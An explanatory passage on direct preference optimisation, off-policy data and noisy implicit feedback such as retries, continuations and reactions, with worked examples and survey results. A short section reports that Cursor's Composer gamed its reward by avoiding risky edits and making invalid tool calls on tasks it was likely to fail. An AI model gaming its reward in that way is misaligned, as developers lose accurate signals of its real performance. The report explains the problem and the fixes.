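# Off-policy preference data and noisy implicit feedback in direct preference optimisation

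## Preference pairs, direct preference optimisation and where the data comes from

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen (the better) and one marked rejected (the worse). Training shifts the model towards responses like the chosen ones. Researchers at Stanford University published the method in 2023, and it is still widely used. Annotators usually mark the responses after reading them side by side, but a company that runs a chatbot can also get these marks from what its users already do.

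Suppose a user asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a landlord, presses retry to get a second answer to the same prompt, reads it and keeps it. The developer's software stores the second answer as chosen and the first as rejected. The developer gets this pair at almost no cost and without asking the user anything.

A preference pair built from a retry may be mislabelled, because the user may have pressed retry out of curiosity rather than dissatisfaction with the first answer. The responses may also come from a different model than the one being trained, either because the chatbot now runs on a newer model or because the developer wants to train another one. This matters because a model usually learns less from text it would not have written itself. Both problems affect training because of how DPO uses each pair, which takes some mathematics to explain.

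### From choices to scores

Most work on preference data starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\sigma(g),\qquad g=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

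Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With equal scores, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The formula therefore allows for people who sometimes pick the worse response, mostly when the two are close, but not for people who choose without comparing them at all. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot show whether a pair held two good responses or two bad ones.

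The older way of using such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it takes two steps. The developer first trains a reward model, a separate network that outputs a score for any prompt and response, until the responses people chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. Reinforcement learning follows, usually with an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The language model writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The literature calls the language model in training the policy, $\pi$, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The goal of the second step is

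$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses the policy writes. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is usually the starting checkpoint. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the policy could drift towards strange responses on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or settle on a single high-scoring answer. The procedure also takes more memory than DPO, with four models loaded at once instead of two (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*).

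### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their derivation starts from a known result: the policy that maximises the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

That is, the optimal policy scales the reference model's probability for each response exponentially with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. A small $\beta$ makes the scaling steep. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which applies the method to updating a model's factual knowledge, derives that the optimal policy's divergence from the reference model is at most the gain in average reward divided by $\beta$. This follows because the optimal policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference model, whose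 penalty is zero.

The trouble with the formula is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which no computer can work out. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the term cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice, written entirely in terms of two language models. The last move is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$ (with $\theta$ for its weights), in the place of $\pi^*$, and to adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The DPO loss, $\mathcal{L}$, is the average over all pairs in the dataset of

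$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is a DPO-implied reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$: the score a response earns by having become more or less probable than it was under the reference model. Papers often shorten this to "implicit reward", a name that invites confusion with implicit feedback from users, to which it has no connection. Once training is over, the same quantity can rank new responses, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used it to build further pairs without an outside judge.

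The margin, $m$, is the DPO-implied reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so the loss on a single pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Its gradient shows what training does with the pair:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training steps go against the gradient, so each one pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the size of this push. It is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair incorrectly by a wide margin, and close to 0 when the model already separates the two correctly. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

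Take the landlord letter, with $\beta=0.1$, the paper's default. At the first step the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5=0.693$. Every pair starts there, whatever it contains. Now suppose that after some training the log-probability of the chosen letter has risen from −80 to −79, while that of the rejected letter has fallen from −75 to −76. The log-ratios are +1 and −1, their difference is 2, the margin is 0.2, and the loss drops to 0.598. Larger movements look like this:

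| Difference in log-ratios | Margin ($\beta=0.1$) | Loss | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2.0 | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.12 |

The rejected letter in the example is still more probable than the chosen one, with a log-probability of −76 against −79. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between how far each letter's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model. If the chosen letter had fallen to −81 and the rejected one to −78, the loss would still be 0.598, even though both letters had become less likely.

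Bad labels do the most damage in the row with a margin of −2. A pair has this margin when the model has come to favour the response marked rejected, perhaps because many other pairs supported that preference. The developer wants a hard push if the label is right, but if the user pressed retry on a whim, the same push works against something the model had right. The loss has no input for confidence, so it gives a careful annotator's verdict and a stray click the same weight. Xiao and colleagues describe DPO as highly sensitive to noisy data for this kind of reason, since the policy overfits to the pairs it gets, whereas a separately trained reward model can smooth over some of the errors.

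Nor does the loss contain any test of whether the labels came from comparisons in the Bradley-Terry sense. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out where DPO ends up without that assumption. If the chosen responses follow a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones a distribution $\pi_l$, and the two draws are independent, the loss is lowest at

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

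Real pairs are seldom independent, but the idealisation is still useful. Training shifts the model towards features that are more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, whatever the reason for the difference. If a chatbot's second attempts tend to be longer than its first, training on a dataset of retries will make the model's responses longer, even if no user cared about length.

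### Who wrote the responses

DPO training computes the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to two stored responses, then updates the policy's weights. Because the model generates no text during training, the stored responses can come from any source. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies training methods partly by whether they sample new responses from the current policy. PPO does this, unlike DPO, though both methods lower the probability of some responses.

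On-policy data consists of responses sampled from the model being trained, at or very near its current state. Off-policy data comes from any other source, whether another model, people or an older version of the same model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms in the same way and counts replayed outputs of earlier policies as off-policy. It also separates this distinction from the one between offline and online training, which in reinforcement learning concerns whether the dataset is fixed or keeps growing through new interaction. In practice the two distinctions tend to coincide, because a fixed dataset becomes off-policy as the model changes.

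Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, split the mismatch into two parts. An initial shift exists if another model generated the dataset. A gradual shift develops as training moves the policy away from its starting checkpoint, even when that checkpoint generated every response. They checked for the initial shift with GPT-2 Large, a small older model, which assigned clearly lower probability to responses from Google's PaLM 2 S than to its own.

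Under their strict definition, data stops being on-policy after the first update, which would make nearly every DPO dataset off-policy. Data can be called near-policy when its responses or prompts come from a recent but slightly outdated version of the model. *OffSeeker* (2026) used such data to train a research agent. It had the fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, paired the two best attempts with the two worst, dropped pairs without a strict difference in score, and trained on the remaining pairs, about 21,000. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* generates new samples while the model is still learning from earlier ones, so the data is always slightly out of date. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses "on-policy" more loosely, to include methods that collect data in batches after each model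 update.

The original DPO experiments covered much of this range. For film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations of each of 25,000 review openings from their own fine-tuned model and made six pairs from each set. For summarisation, they reused human judgements of text from a different, similarly trained model. For dialogue, they used a public set of 170,000 conversations with responses from a large, unidentified model. They had no matching starting checkpoint for the dialogue data, so they fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used it as the reference, to narrow the gap between the reference and the model that produced the responses.

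Being off-policy is a property of the data, and the same loss works with on-policy data too. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the two by keeping a loss closely related to DPO's fixed and changing only whether the responses came from a stored dataset or from the current policy. Responses from the current policy gave better results in their tests, but *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that the better source differs from one model to another.

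The landlord letters can belong to any of these categories. They are near-policy if the developer trains the deployed checkpoint on last week's retries. They become off-policy if the developer saves them for next year's model or uses them to train a smaller model from another family, even if the labels are accurate.

### What the user said and what the user did

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user was asked for, such as a star rating or a choice between two answers. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and rank the replies, collects it on a large scale. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which someone else infers a judgement, such as a retry, an edit, a complaint in the next message, or leaving. The practical reason to use it, according to Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, is that asking users directly disrupts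 the conversation. In one of their examples, a user asks the chatbot to label the y-axis of a plot it has just drawn, which implies that the plot fell short. They also found that training a model towards responses that drew praise and away from those that drew complaints can make the model worse.

Preference data can come from more than typed messages and buttons. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) trained reward models on traces of how people behaved while reading, such as the position of the head in front of the screen. Reward models that saw only the question and the responses reached an accuracy of about 0.55, barely above guessing. Behavioural traces had far more weight in the study's models than response length, which is often the strongest feature in ordinary reward models.

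All such signals record behaviour, from which a developer must infer the user's judgement. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for adapting a model to individual users, states the assumption this inference needs. Developers cannot observe satisfaction directly, so the method assumes that when a user steps in with feedback, the next response is better for that user on average. This can fail in any single case because the model may misread the feedback, the message may move the task along instead of correcting the previous response, or the user's goal may have changed. The DPO loss requires a stronger assumption about the landlord letters, namely that this user compared these two drafts and preferred the second.

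## Which user actions to log and what each one measures

Most of the user actions that a chatbot's software can record concern a single response, such as giving an answer a heart, complaining about it or closing the window. Few compare two drafts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three criteria used at Meta to choose among these signals: a signal should be plentiful, correlate with long-term satisfaction, and be clearly positive or negative. In practice, plentiful signals tend to be ambiguous.

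### Retrying, continuing and leaving

A retry leaves two responses to the same prompt in the log, which is the form DPO needs. Retries can be very common. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters, reported that users retried about 20% of responses, or 14 million a day. Role-play probably encourages retries because trying a different line is part of the game, and an assistant for office work could see far fewer. A retry most plausibly measures a wish for a different response, but it doesn't show why the user wanted one. Retry data also leaves out users who disliked a response but put up with it.

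Some users retry by typing another message instead of pressing the retry button. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a user who asked for prompts for designing phone wallpaper, then resent the request with the word "Best" added. Another user, who had already received a second batch of 20 summer-camp themes, typed "give me 20 more". The paper classes both as repeat attempts without feedback, but the second user may have liked the ideas and wanted more.

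Continuing or leaving is the most abundant signal, since one or the other follows every response. Chai's conversations averaged about 11 responses, so roughly one response in eleven was the last. In a social app, staying probably means that the user is enjoying the conversation, but with an assistant it may mean the opposite. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) points out that people may leave without giving any positive feedback because they have their answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found that conversations with a coding assistant used inside Google lasted about 10 turns when sentiment was negative, compared with 6 when it was positive and 4 when it was neutral. The developers in the negative conversations often stayed because their problem was still unsolved.

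### Edits, acceptance and copying

Chai's users edited about 3% of responses. The company took an edit as a sign of strong frustration, since users who edited had typically already retried several times. In a writing tool, an edit could equally mean the draft was good enough to be worth fixing. Either way, the edited text shows what the user wanted in more detail than any button can. Because the user wrote part of it, the edited text is also off-policy for any model.

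Coding tools can also log whether the model's edits survive. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues measure how often edits by Composer, Cursor's coding model, persist in the user's codebase. They also based part of the model's reward on its edits, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it didn't write. The team noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Persistence measures only the edits a model makes, so a developer also has to track how often it makes them.

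For autocomplete, each suggestion shown is either accepted or not, so the label comes free every time. Cursor's autocomplete model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain with a simplified example how to turn acceptance into a reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

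$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model does best by staying silent whenever $p$ is below 25%. Training with a more elaborate version of this reward produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions, with an accept rate 28% higher.

A programmer can accept a suggestion with one keypress and delete the code a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* therefore gives two figures for a newer model behind its Copilot assistant. The acceptance rate was 12% higher, and users accepted and kept 20% more characters. Retention is the stricter measure, but GitHub's *Research* (2022), which compared usage data with a survey of Copilot users, found that the acceptance rate tracked how productive people felt more closely than the number of retained suggestions did.

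Chat has no accept key, so the closest equivalent is the copy button. Copying suggests the user had a use for the text, but some people copy an answer to check it elsewhere, and many read what they need and copy nothing. An interface can also log mouse movements. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* reports that these match eye movements more closely on long responses, because readers have to scroll. Its reward model, trained on such behaviour, predicted preferences for DPO. The resulting model improved more than one trained with an ordinary text-based reward model.

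### Complaints, corrections and thanks

Users often judge a response in their next message. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of these messages across about 36,000 turns from 372 Google developers over nine weeks. Around 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive, while the developers pressed thumbs up or thumbs down on only 0.6%. The automatic labels matched human ones in 85% of negative cases and 69% of positive ones. Pasted error messages caused many of the early mistakes because the classifier mistook them for anger, so the researchers had to separate out the words the developer had typed.

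Tone measures how the user saw the response, and the user may be wrong. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes someone who told ChatGPT it must be mistaken because a friend "got a 84/100". Still, messages like this were among the strongest negative predictors of continued use. Thanks often came at the end of a successful exchange.

A complaint can also reveal what was wrong. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) sorts follow-up feedback into five kinds: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error with a correction, pointing one out without a correction, asking for clarification, and praise. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) took the negative kinds and used a model to judge whether each complaint would hold for anyone who asked the same question. Only 47.9% did. If a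 user asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan, the first recipe was not at fault, and it would be a mistake to train every future answer on that complaint.

Researchers disagree about how useful the remaining complaints are. Liu and colleagues tried to improve models with the content of the feedback as well as its polarity. This helped on MTBench, a test with short questions, but not on the longer and more complex questions of WildBench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the signal is stronger than this suggests. They asked models to revise responses from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. But their automatic check for whether an issue was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators on these conversations. The experiment also tested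 revision rather than training, and complaints that help a model repair individual answers may still be unreliable as training labels.

### Hearts and thumbs

Reactions are judgements that users volunteer. They are easy to interpret but very rare. Users of Meta's AI chatbot gave a heart, or "love reaction", to about 0.1% of its messages. Han and colleagues checked whether reactions on a person's first day predicted activity in the second week. When the share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of being active that week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who like a product may both stay longer and give more hearts.

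Hearts mostly measure warmth. They clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bonded with the AI. Users often gave them while saying goodbye, but seldom for correct refusals. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score from a reward model trained on hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often live users gave hearts. The model predicts this one reaction well, but the researchers warn against using it without separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

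### The Chai trials

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues ran the main public test of retry labels, reported in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (March 2023). They ran live experiments on the Chai app with GPT-J 6B, an open six-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on novels and other literature. They first trained a much smaller reward model, based on GPT-2, to predict users' behaviour from logged conversations. The chatbot then wrote four responses to each message, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. A control group used the same chatbot without the reward model.

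The retry label marked a response as bad if the user regenerated it and as good otherwise. The continuation label marked the last responses in each conversation as bad and all earlier ones as good. Of the cut-offs the team tried, marking the last two responses as bad worked best. Under that rule, if a user replied "thanks, bye" to an answer, that answer would be labelled bad, because the chatbot's goodbye would be the only response after it.

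In the first comparison, which used 12 million labelled responses, continuation labels lengthened the average conversation by 50.9% and retry labels by 20.6%. More data helped, as retry labels had lengthened it by only 8.6% with 1.5 million responses. Continuation labels had an advantage in this test because it measured almost the same thing they recorded.

The team then ran a 30-day test with new users and also measured retention, the share of people who used the chatbot on a given day after their first conversation. One reward model predicted whether the conversation would continue, another whether the user would not retry, and a third whether both would happen. The changes below are relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

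| Reward model's target | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Retry labels barely lengthened conversations, where continuation labels had done better, but they raised retention by twice as much as continuation labels. The best signal therefore depends on the goal, and a developer who looked only at conversation length would have discarded the label that did more for retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the two single labels is fairly clear, but the combined label's lead over retry labels alone is not. It is unclear why retry labels did so well. All three reward models cut retries by about the same amount, so fewer retries cannot be the whole explanation.

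Star ratings did worse. Chai asked for a rating on 5% of responses, and 84.3% of the ratings it received were the top score of four stars. A reward model trained to pick out four-star responses lengthened conversations by 1.2%, within the margin of error. One trained to separate three or four stars from the rest lengthened them by 9.8%, because when most ratings are the top score, the useful information is in the few low ones.

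The trials did not use DPO, because they changed which response the user saw without changing the chatbot's weights. Irvine and colleagues also used retries to label responses one at a time, and never paired a rejected response with its replacement. Their results are good evidence that retries contain information about what keeps people on a role-play app, but the researchers did not test whether the second response in each retry is better than the first. The reward model worked about as well on Pygmalion, a version of GPT-J with different fine-tuning, as on the team's own chatbot, which is relevant to reusing data across models.

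### Clues in the next message

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) tested even simpler signals, such as whether the user replied, how long the reply was and whether it sounded happy. They used 3.1 million messages written by BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta, and users' replies to them. They trained a classifier to predict each signal, used it to score 20 candidate responses from a three-billion-parameter BlenderBot model and kept the response with the highest score. Crowdworkers compared the chosen responses with the ordinary model's, and a language model checked them for unwanted behaviour. In the table, net preference is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

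| Signal used for selection | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Reply is not negative, at least 5 words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Reply is joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The first signal, whether the user replies at all, is close to Chai's continuation label. Selecting for it had lengthened conversations on Chai, but the crowdworkers saw no improvement in the responses it selected. Pang and colleagues suspect that it favoured messages that provoke people into answering. Selecting for long replies gave the largest gain, but a long reply can be a tirade, and the chatbot became unfriendly more often. Selecting for joyful replies did nearly as well and halved the share of controversial messages. If a developer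 has the text of the next message, its tone is worth recording as well as whether the user replied.

### What Meta kept

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), working on a larger and more recent system, reached a cautious conclusion about all such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 successive versions of a social chat model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict five user actions: continuing the conversation within 10 minutes, a heart, a thumbs up, a thumbs down, and written feedback. They mention that users also regenerate responses, but this is not one of the five.

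The team kept only the predictors for continuing and for a thumbs up, because they performed consistently and their scores agreed well with those of a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. It used them only as extra scores when ranking candidate responses for the training set, and left them out of the reward for reinforcement learning because the model could have exploited their biases. Annotators' judgements remained the main signal, since the team could control their quality and found user behaviour noisy even after heavy filtering.

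### What to store for each event

A developer who logs only "user pressed retry" cannot later build a pair from it or find out why the pair was wrong. The landlord letter from the previous section would need a record like this:

| What to store | Example |
|---|---|
| Full context | System prompt, earlier messages, the attached lease |
| Every response shown, in order | Draft 1, then draft 2 after a retry |
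| Model version | The exact checkpoint behind each draft |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.8, one candidate per draft |
| Log-probabilities | One value for each token of each draft |
| Latency and delivery | Draft 1 began after 2 seconds and streamed; draft 2 came from a cache |
| Response kept | The user went back to draft 1 and copied it |
| Consent | Training use allowed, with the date and terms |

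The log should keep the order of the drafts together with the response the user kept. In this record, the usual rule of marking the later draft as chosen would have reversed the pair's labels. The sampling settings should include any selection step. On Chai, each response shown was the best of four, so a developer who treated it as an ordinary sample would misjudge how the model usually writes.

Log-probabilities record how likely each token was under the model when it generated the response. DPO does not need them, but they let a developer measure how far the current model has moved from the one that generated the response. Some reinforcement learning methods depend on them. For example, Nie and colleagues weight each update by the ratio of a text's probability under the training copy of the model to its probability under the copy that generated it. Recovering log-probabilities later requires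 the same checkpoint and settings, which the developer may no longer have.

Differences in how responses are delivered can look like differences in quality. When Irvine and colleagues artificially delayed Chai's responses by one second, conversations became 3.0% shorter; a two-second delay made them 6.1% shorter. More surprisingly, showing a response all at once can count against it. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. For repeated prompts, the site randomly either streamed a fresh answer or showed a stored one all at once. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once, and visitors more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect. A preference pair with one cached response and one streamed response may therefore record a preference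 for streaming.

The log should also keep failures. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). The model learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because they never counted against it. The team fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

The record that holds the responses also has to show whether the user consented to their use. The developer can then exclude people who never gave consent and, when someone withdraws it, find and delete every pair built from their conversation. Meta's pipeline removes identifying details before conversations reach annotators or training, but this does not establish whether a user agreed to the use.

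## Why pairs built from retries contradict one another

Suppose two tenants each ask a chatbot for a letter about a broken boiler and press retry once. One gets a formal draft and then a friendly one, and the other gets a friendly draft and then a formal one. If the developer always marks the later draft as chosen, the dataset contains one pair with the friendly letter chosen and one with the formal letter chosen. At the start of DPO training both pairs have the same weight, so their effects on the model largely cancel.

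The tenants may have had no opinion about tone. They may have been curious or in a hurry, or they may really have disagreed. Collecting more retries removes only some of the resulting errors. A small model shows how quickly these errors add up.

### How often the second response is better

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose the quality of a chatbot's responses varies evenly between 0 and 1, everyone agrees on it, and users press retry whenever it falls below a threshold $t$. The discarded response then lies between 0 and $t$, while the fresh one can land anywhere. With probability $1-t$ it lands above the threshold and is certainly better. With probability $t$ it lands below, where it has an even chance of being better, because both responses now come from the same range. Altogether,

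$$P(\text{fresh beats discarded})=(1-t)+\frac{t}{2}=1-\frac{t}{2}$$

At $t=0.5$, 75% of the labels are right, so a quarter are wrong even though every user retried out of dissatisfaction. Fussier users make the labels worse. At $t=0.9$ only 55% are right, and the labels from a user who retries everything are right half the time, which is no better than chance.

Suppose dissatisfaction causes only 60% of retries and the other 40% carry no information, so their labels are right half the time. The share of correct labels falls to $0.6\times0.75+0.4\times0.5=0.65$. The flip rate $\varepsilon$, the share of pairs with reversed labels, is therefore 0.35.

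A flip rate this high makes strong preferences look weak. Take two responses, A and B, and let 90% of users prefer A. The dataset shows A as chosen when a user prefers A and the label is right, or when a user prefers B and the label is wrong. If $p$ is the true share of users who prefer A, the share of labels in favour of A is

$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=0.65\times0.90+0.35\times0.10=0.62$$

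In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of the choice, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Here the gap drops from 2.20 to 0.49. The table gives the same calculation for other flip rates, and the chance that two labels for these responses contradict each other.

| Flip rate ε | Labels in favour of A | Log-odds | Chance that two labels conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 | 18% |
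| 0.10 | 82% | 1.52 | 30% |
| 0.20 | 74% | 1.05 | 38% |
| 0.35 | 62% | 0.49 | 47% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

As long as the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, a developer can identify the right response by collecting enough labels and taking the majority. For a close comparison, flipped labels multiply the number needed by about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 11 at a flip rate of 0.35. A developer who knows the flip rate can also correct the loss for it. Both methods assume that errors are equally likely for all pairs, whatever the responses contain, but many of the reasons people press retry violate that assumption.

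### Retries that are not complaints

Some people retry to see what else the model can write. A ChatGPT user who posted *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?* on OpenAI's forum had always used the Regenerate button to collect several versions of an answer and choose among them. If the developer marks the last version as chosen and the earlier ones as rejected, the user's favourite may well be one of the rejected versions.

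This is even more likely with fiction. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) studied story requests in WildChat, a public archive of ChatGPT conversations. It grouped similar prompts into 24,291 trees, each of which shows how people varied one basic idea. In one example, a user who had asked for a story about Pikachu against Ryu, a video game fighter, changed the opponent to Thor. That change hardly suggests the user disliked the first story. These users rewrote their prompts instead of pressing retry, but software that looks for repeated requests could easily misclassify the second prompt as another attempt at the first. Searching only within a conversation would miss most of these revisions, since 94.2% of the revised prompts came in a different conversation from the version they most resembled.

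Users also retry because of problems with how a response is delivered, such as slowness. In the Cloudscape Design System, Amazon's guidelines for interface designers, regeneration works the same way whether the first response was complete or the user had stopped it partway. If the tenant stops a slow letter after one paragraph and tries again, the developer's log pairs a fragment with a finished letter. A model trained on that pair learns something about finishing a letter, but nothing about what to write to a landlord.

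Speed seems to change what people do more than which answer they prefer. Chen and colleagues separated the effect of speed from that of content by using congestion at the model providers, which slowed some answers for reasons outside users' control. In 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, slower streamed answers did not win detectably more votes, but each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. In 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, people were also less likely to continue after a reply slowed by congestion. These results are about people leaving a conversation rather than retrying, but a developer who labels the last response in each conversation as bad will still mark down some good responses because the servers were busy.

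People also change their minds about what they want, often because they have read the first answer. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop without mentioning length, received one and replied "SHORTER". A shorter bio is better for the revised request, but the longer one may have been a good answer to the original. If the developer stores both under the original prompt, the pair trains the model to write short bios for people who didn't ask for them.

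### Keeping a response without liking it

A user who stops retrying may have found a good response or may have lost patience. In *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked 107 users to look back through their own conversations and describe what had gone wrong in 511 disappointing responses. The users often did nothing about a bad response, and when they did try something, such as reusing the prompt or making the request more specific, 72% of the problems remained unsolved. Users who knew little about language models were especially likely to do nothing or repeat the prompt.

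Chatbots have improved since 2023, so the figure may be lower today, but it gives a sense of scale. If 72% of second responses also fell below the user's threshold, then under the model above, the share of correct labels would be $0.28+0.72/2=0.64$, before counting any retries made out of curiosity or impatience. In most of those pairs, the user would also dislike the chosen response.

DPO treats each pair as the result of a comparison, but many users never see the two responses together. Under Cloudscape's guidelines, the new response replaces the original, and the ChatGPT user on the forum complained that earlier answers had disappeared and could not be restored. These users either compare the second response with their memory of the first or judge the second by itself.

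People can express quite different preferences when they judge outputs one at a time than when they judge them side by side. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) describes a flashcard app in which students learned difficult English words using mnemonics written by a language model. Students rated some mnemonics one at a time and chose between others side by side. Both methods produced a winner for 80 pairs, but they agreed on only 67.5% of them. Part of the gap comes from averaging the ratings of different students. But these students explicitly judged each mnemonic, whereas a user who retries gives at most one negative judgement and often says nothing about the replacement.

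### Users who disagree

Contradictions would remain even if every user compared both responses with care. Suppose three tenants rank three drafts of the letter as follows.

| Tenant | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Firm | Friendly | Short |
| Ben | Friendly | Short | Firm |
| Chloe | Short | Firm | Friendly |

When the developer pools the tenants' choices, the preferences form a cycle, even though each tenant is consistent and no label is wrong. The firm draft beats the friendly one, the friendly draft beats the short one, and the short draft beats the firm one, each by two votes to one.

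In the Bradley-Terry model, a two-to-one preference requires a score gap of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The three gaps would have to satisfy

$$(r_{\text{firm}}-r_{\text{friendly}})+(r_{\text{friendly}}-r_{\text{short}})+(r_{\text{short}}-r_{\text{firm}})=3\ln 2\approx2.08$$

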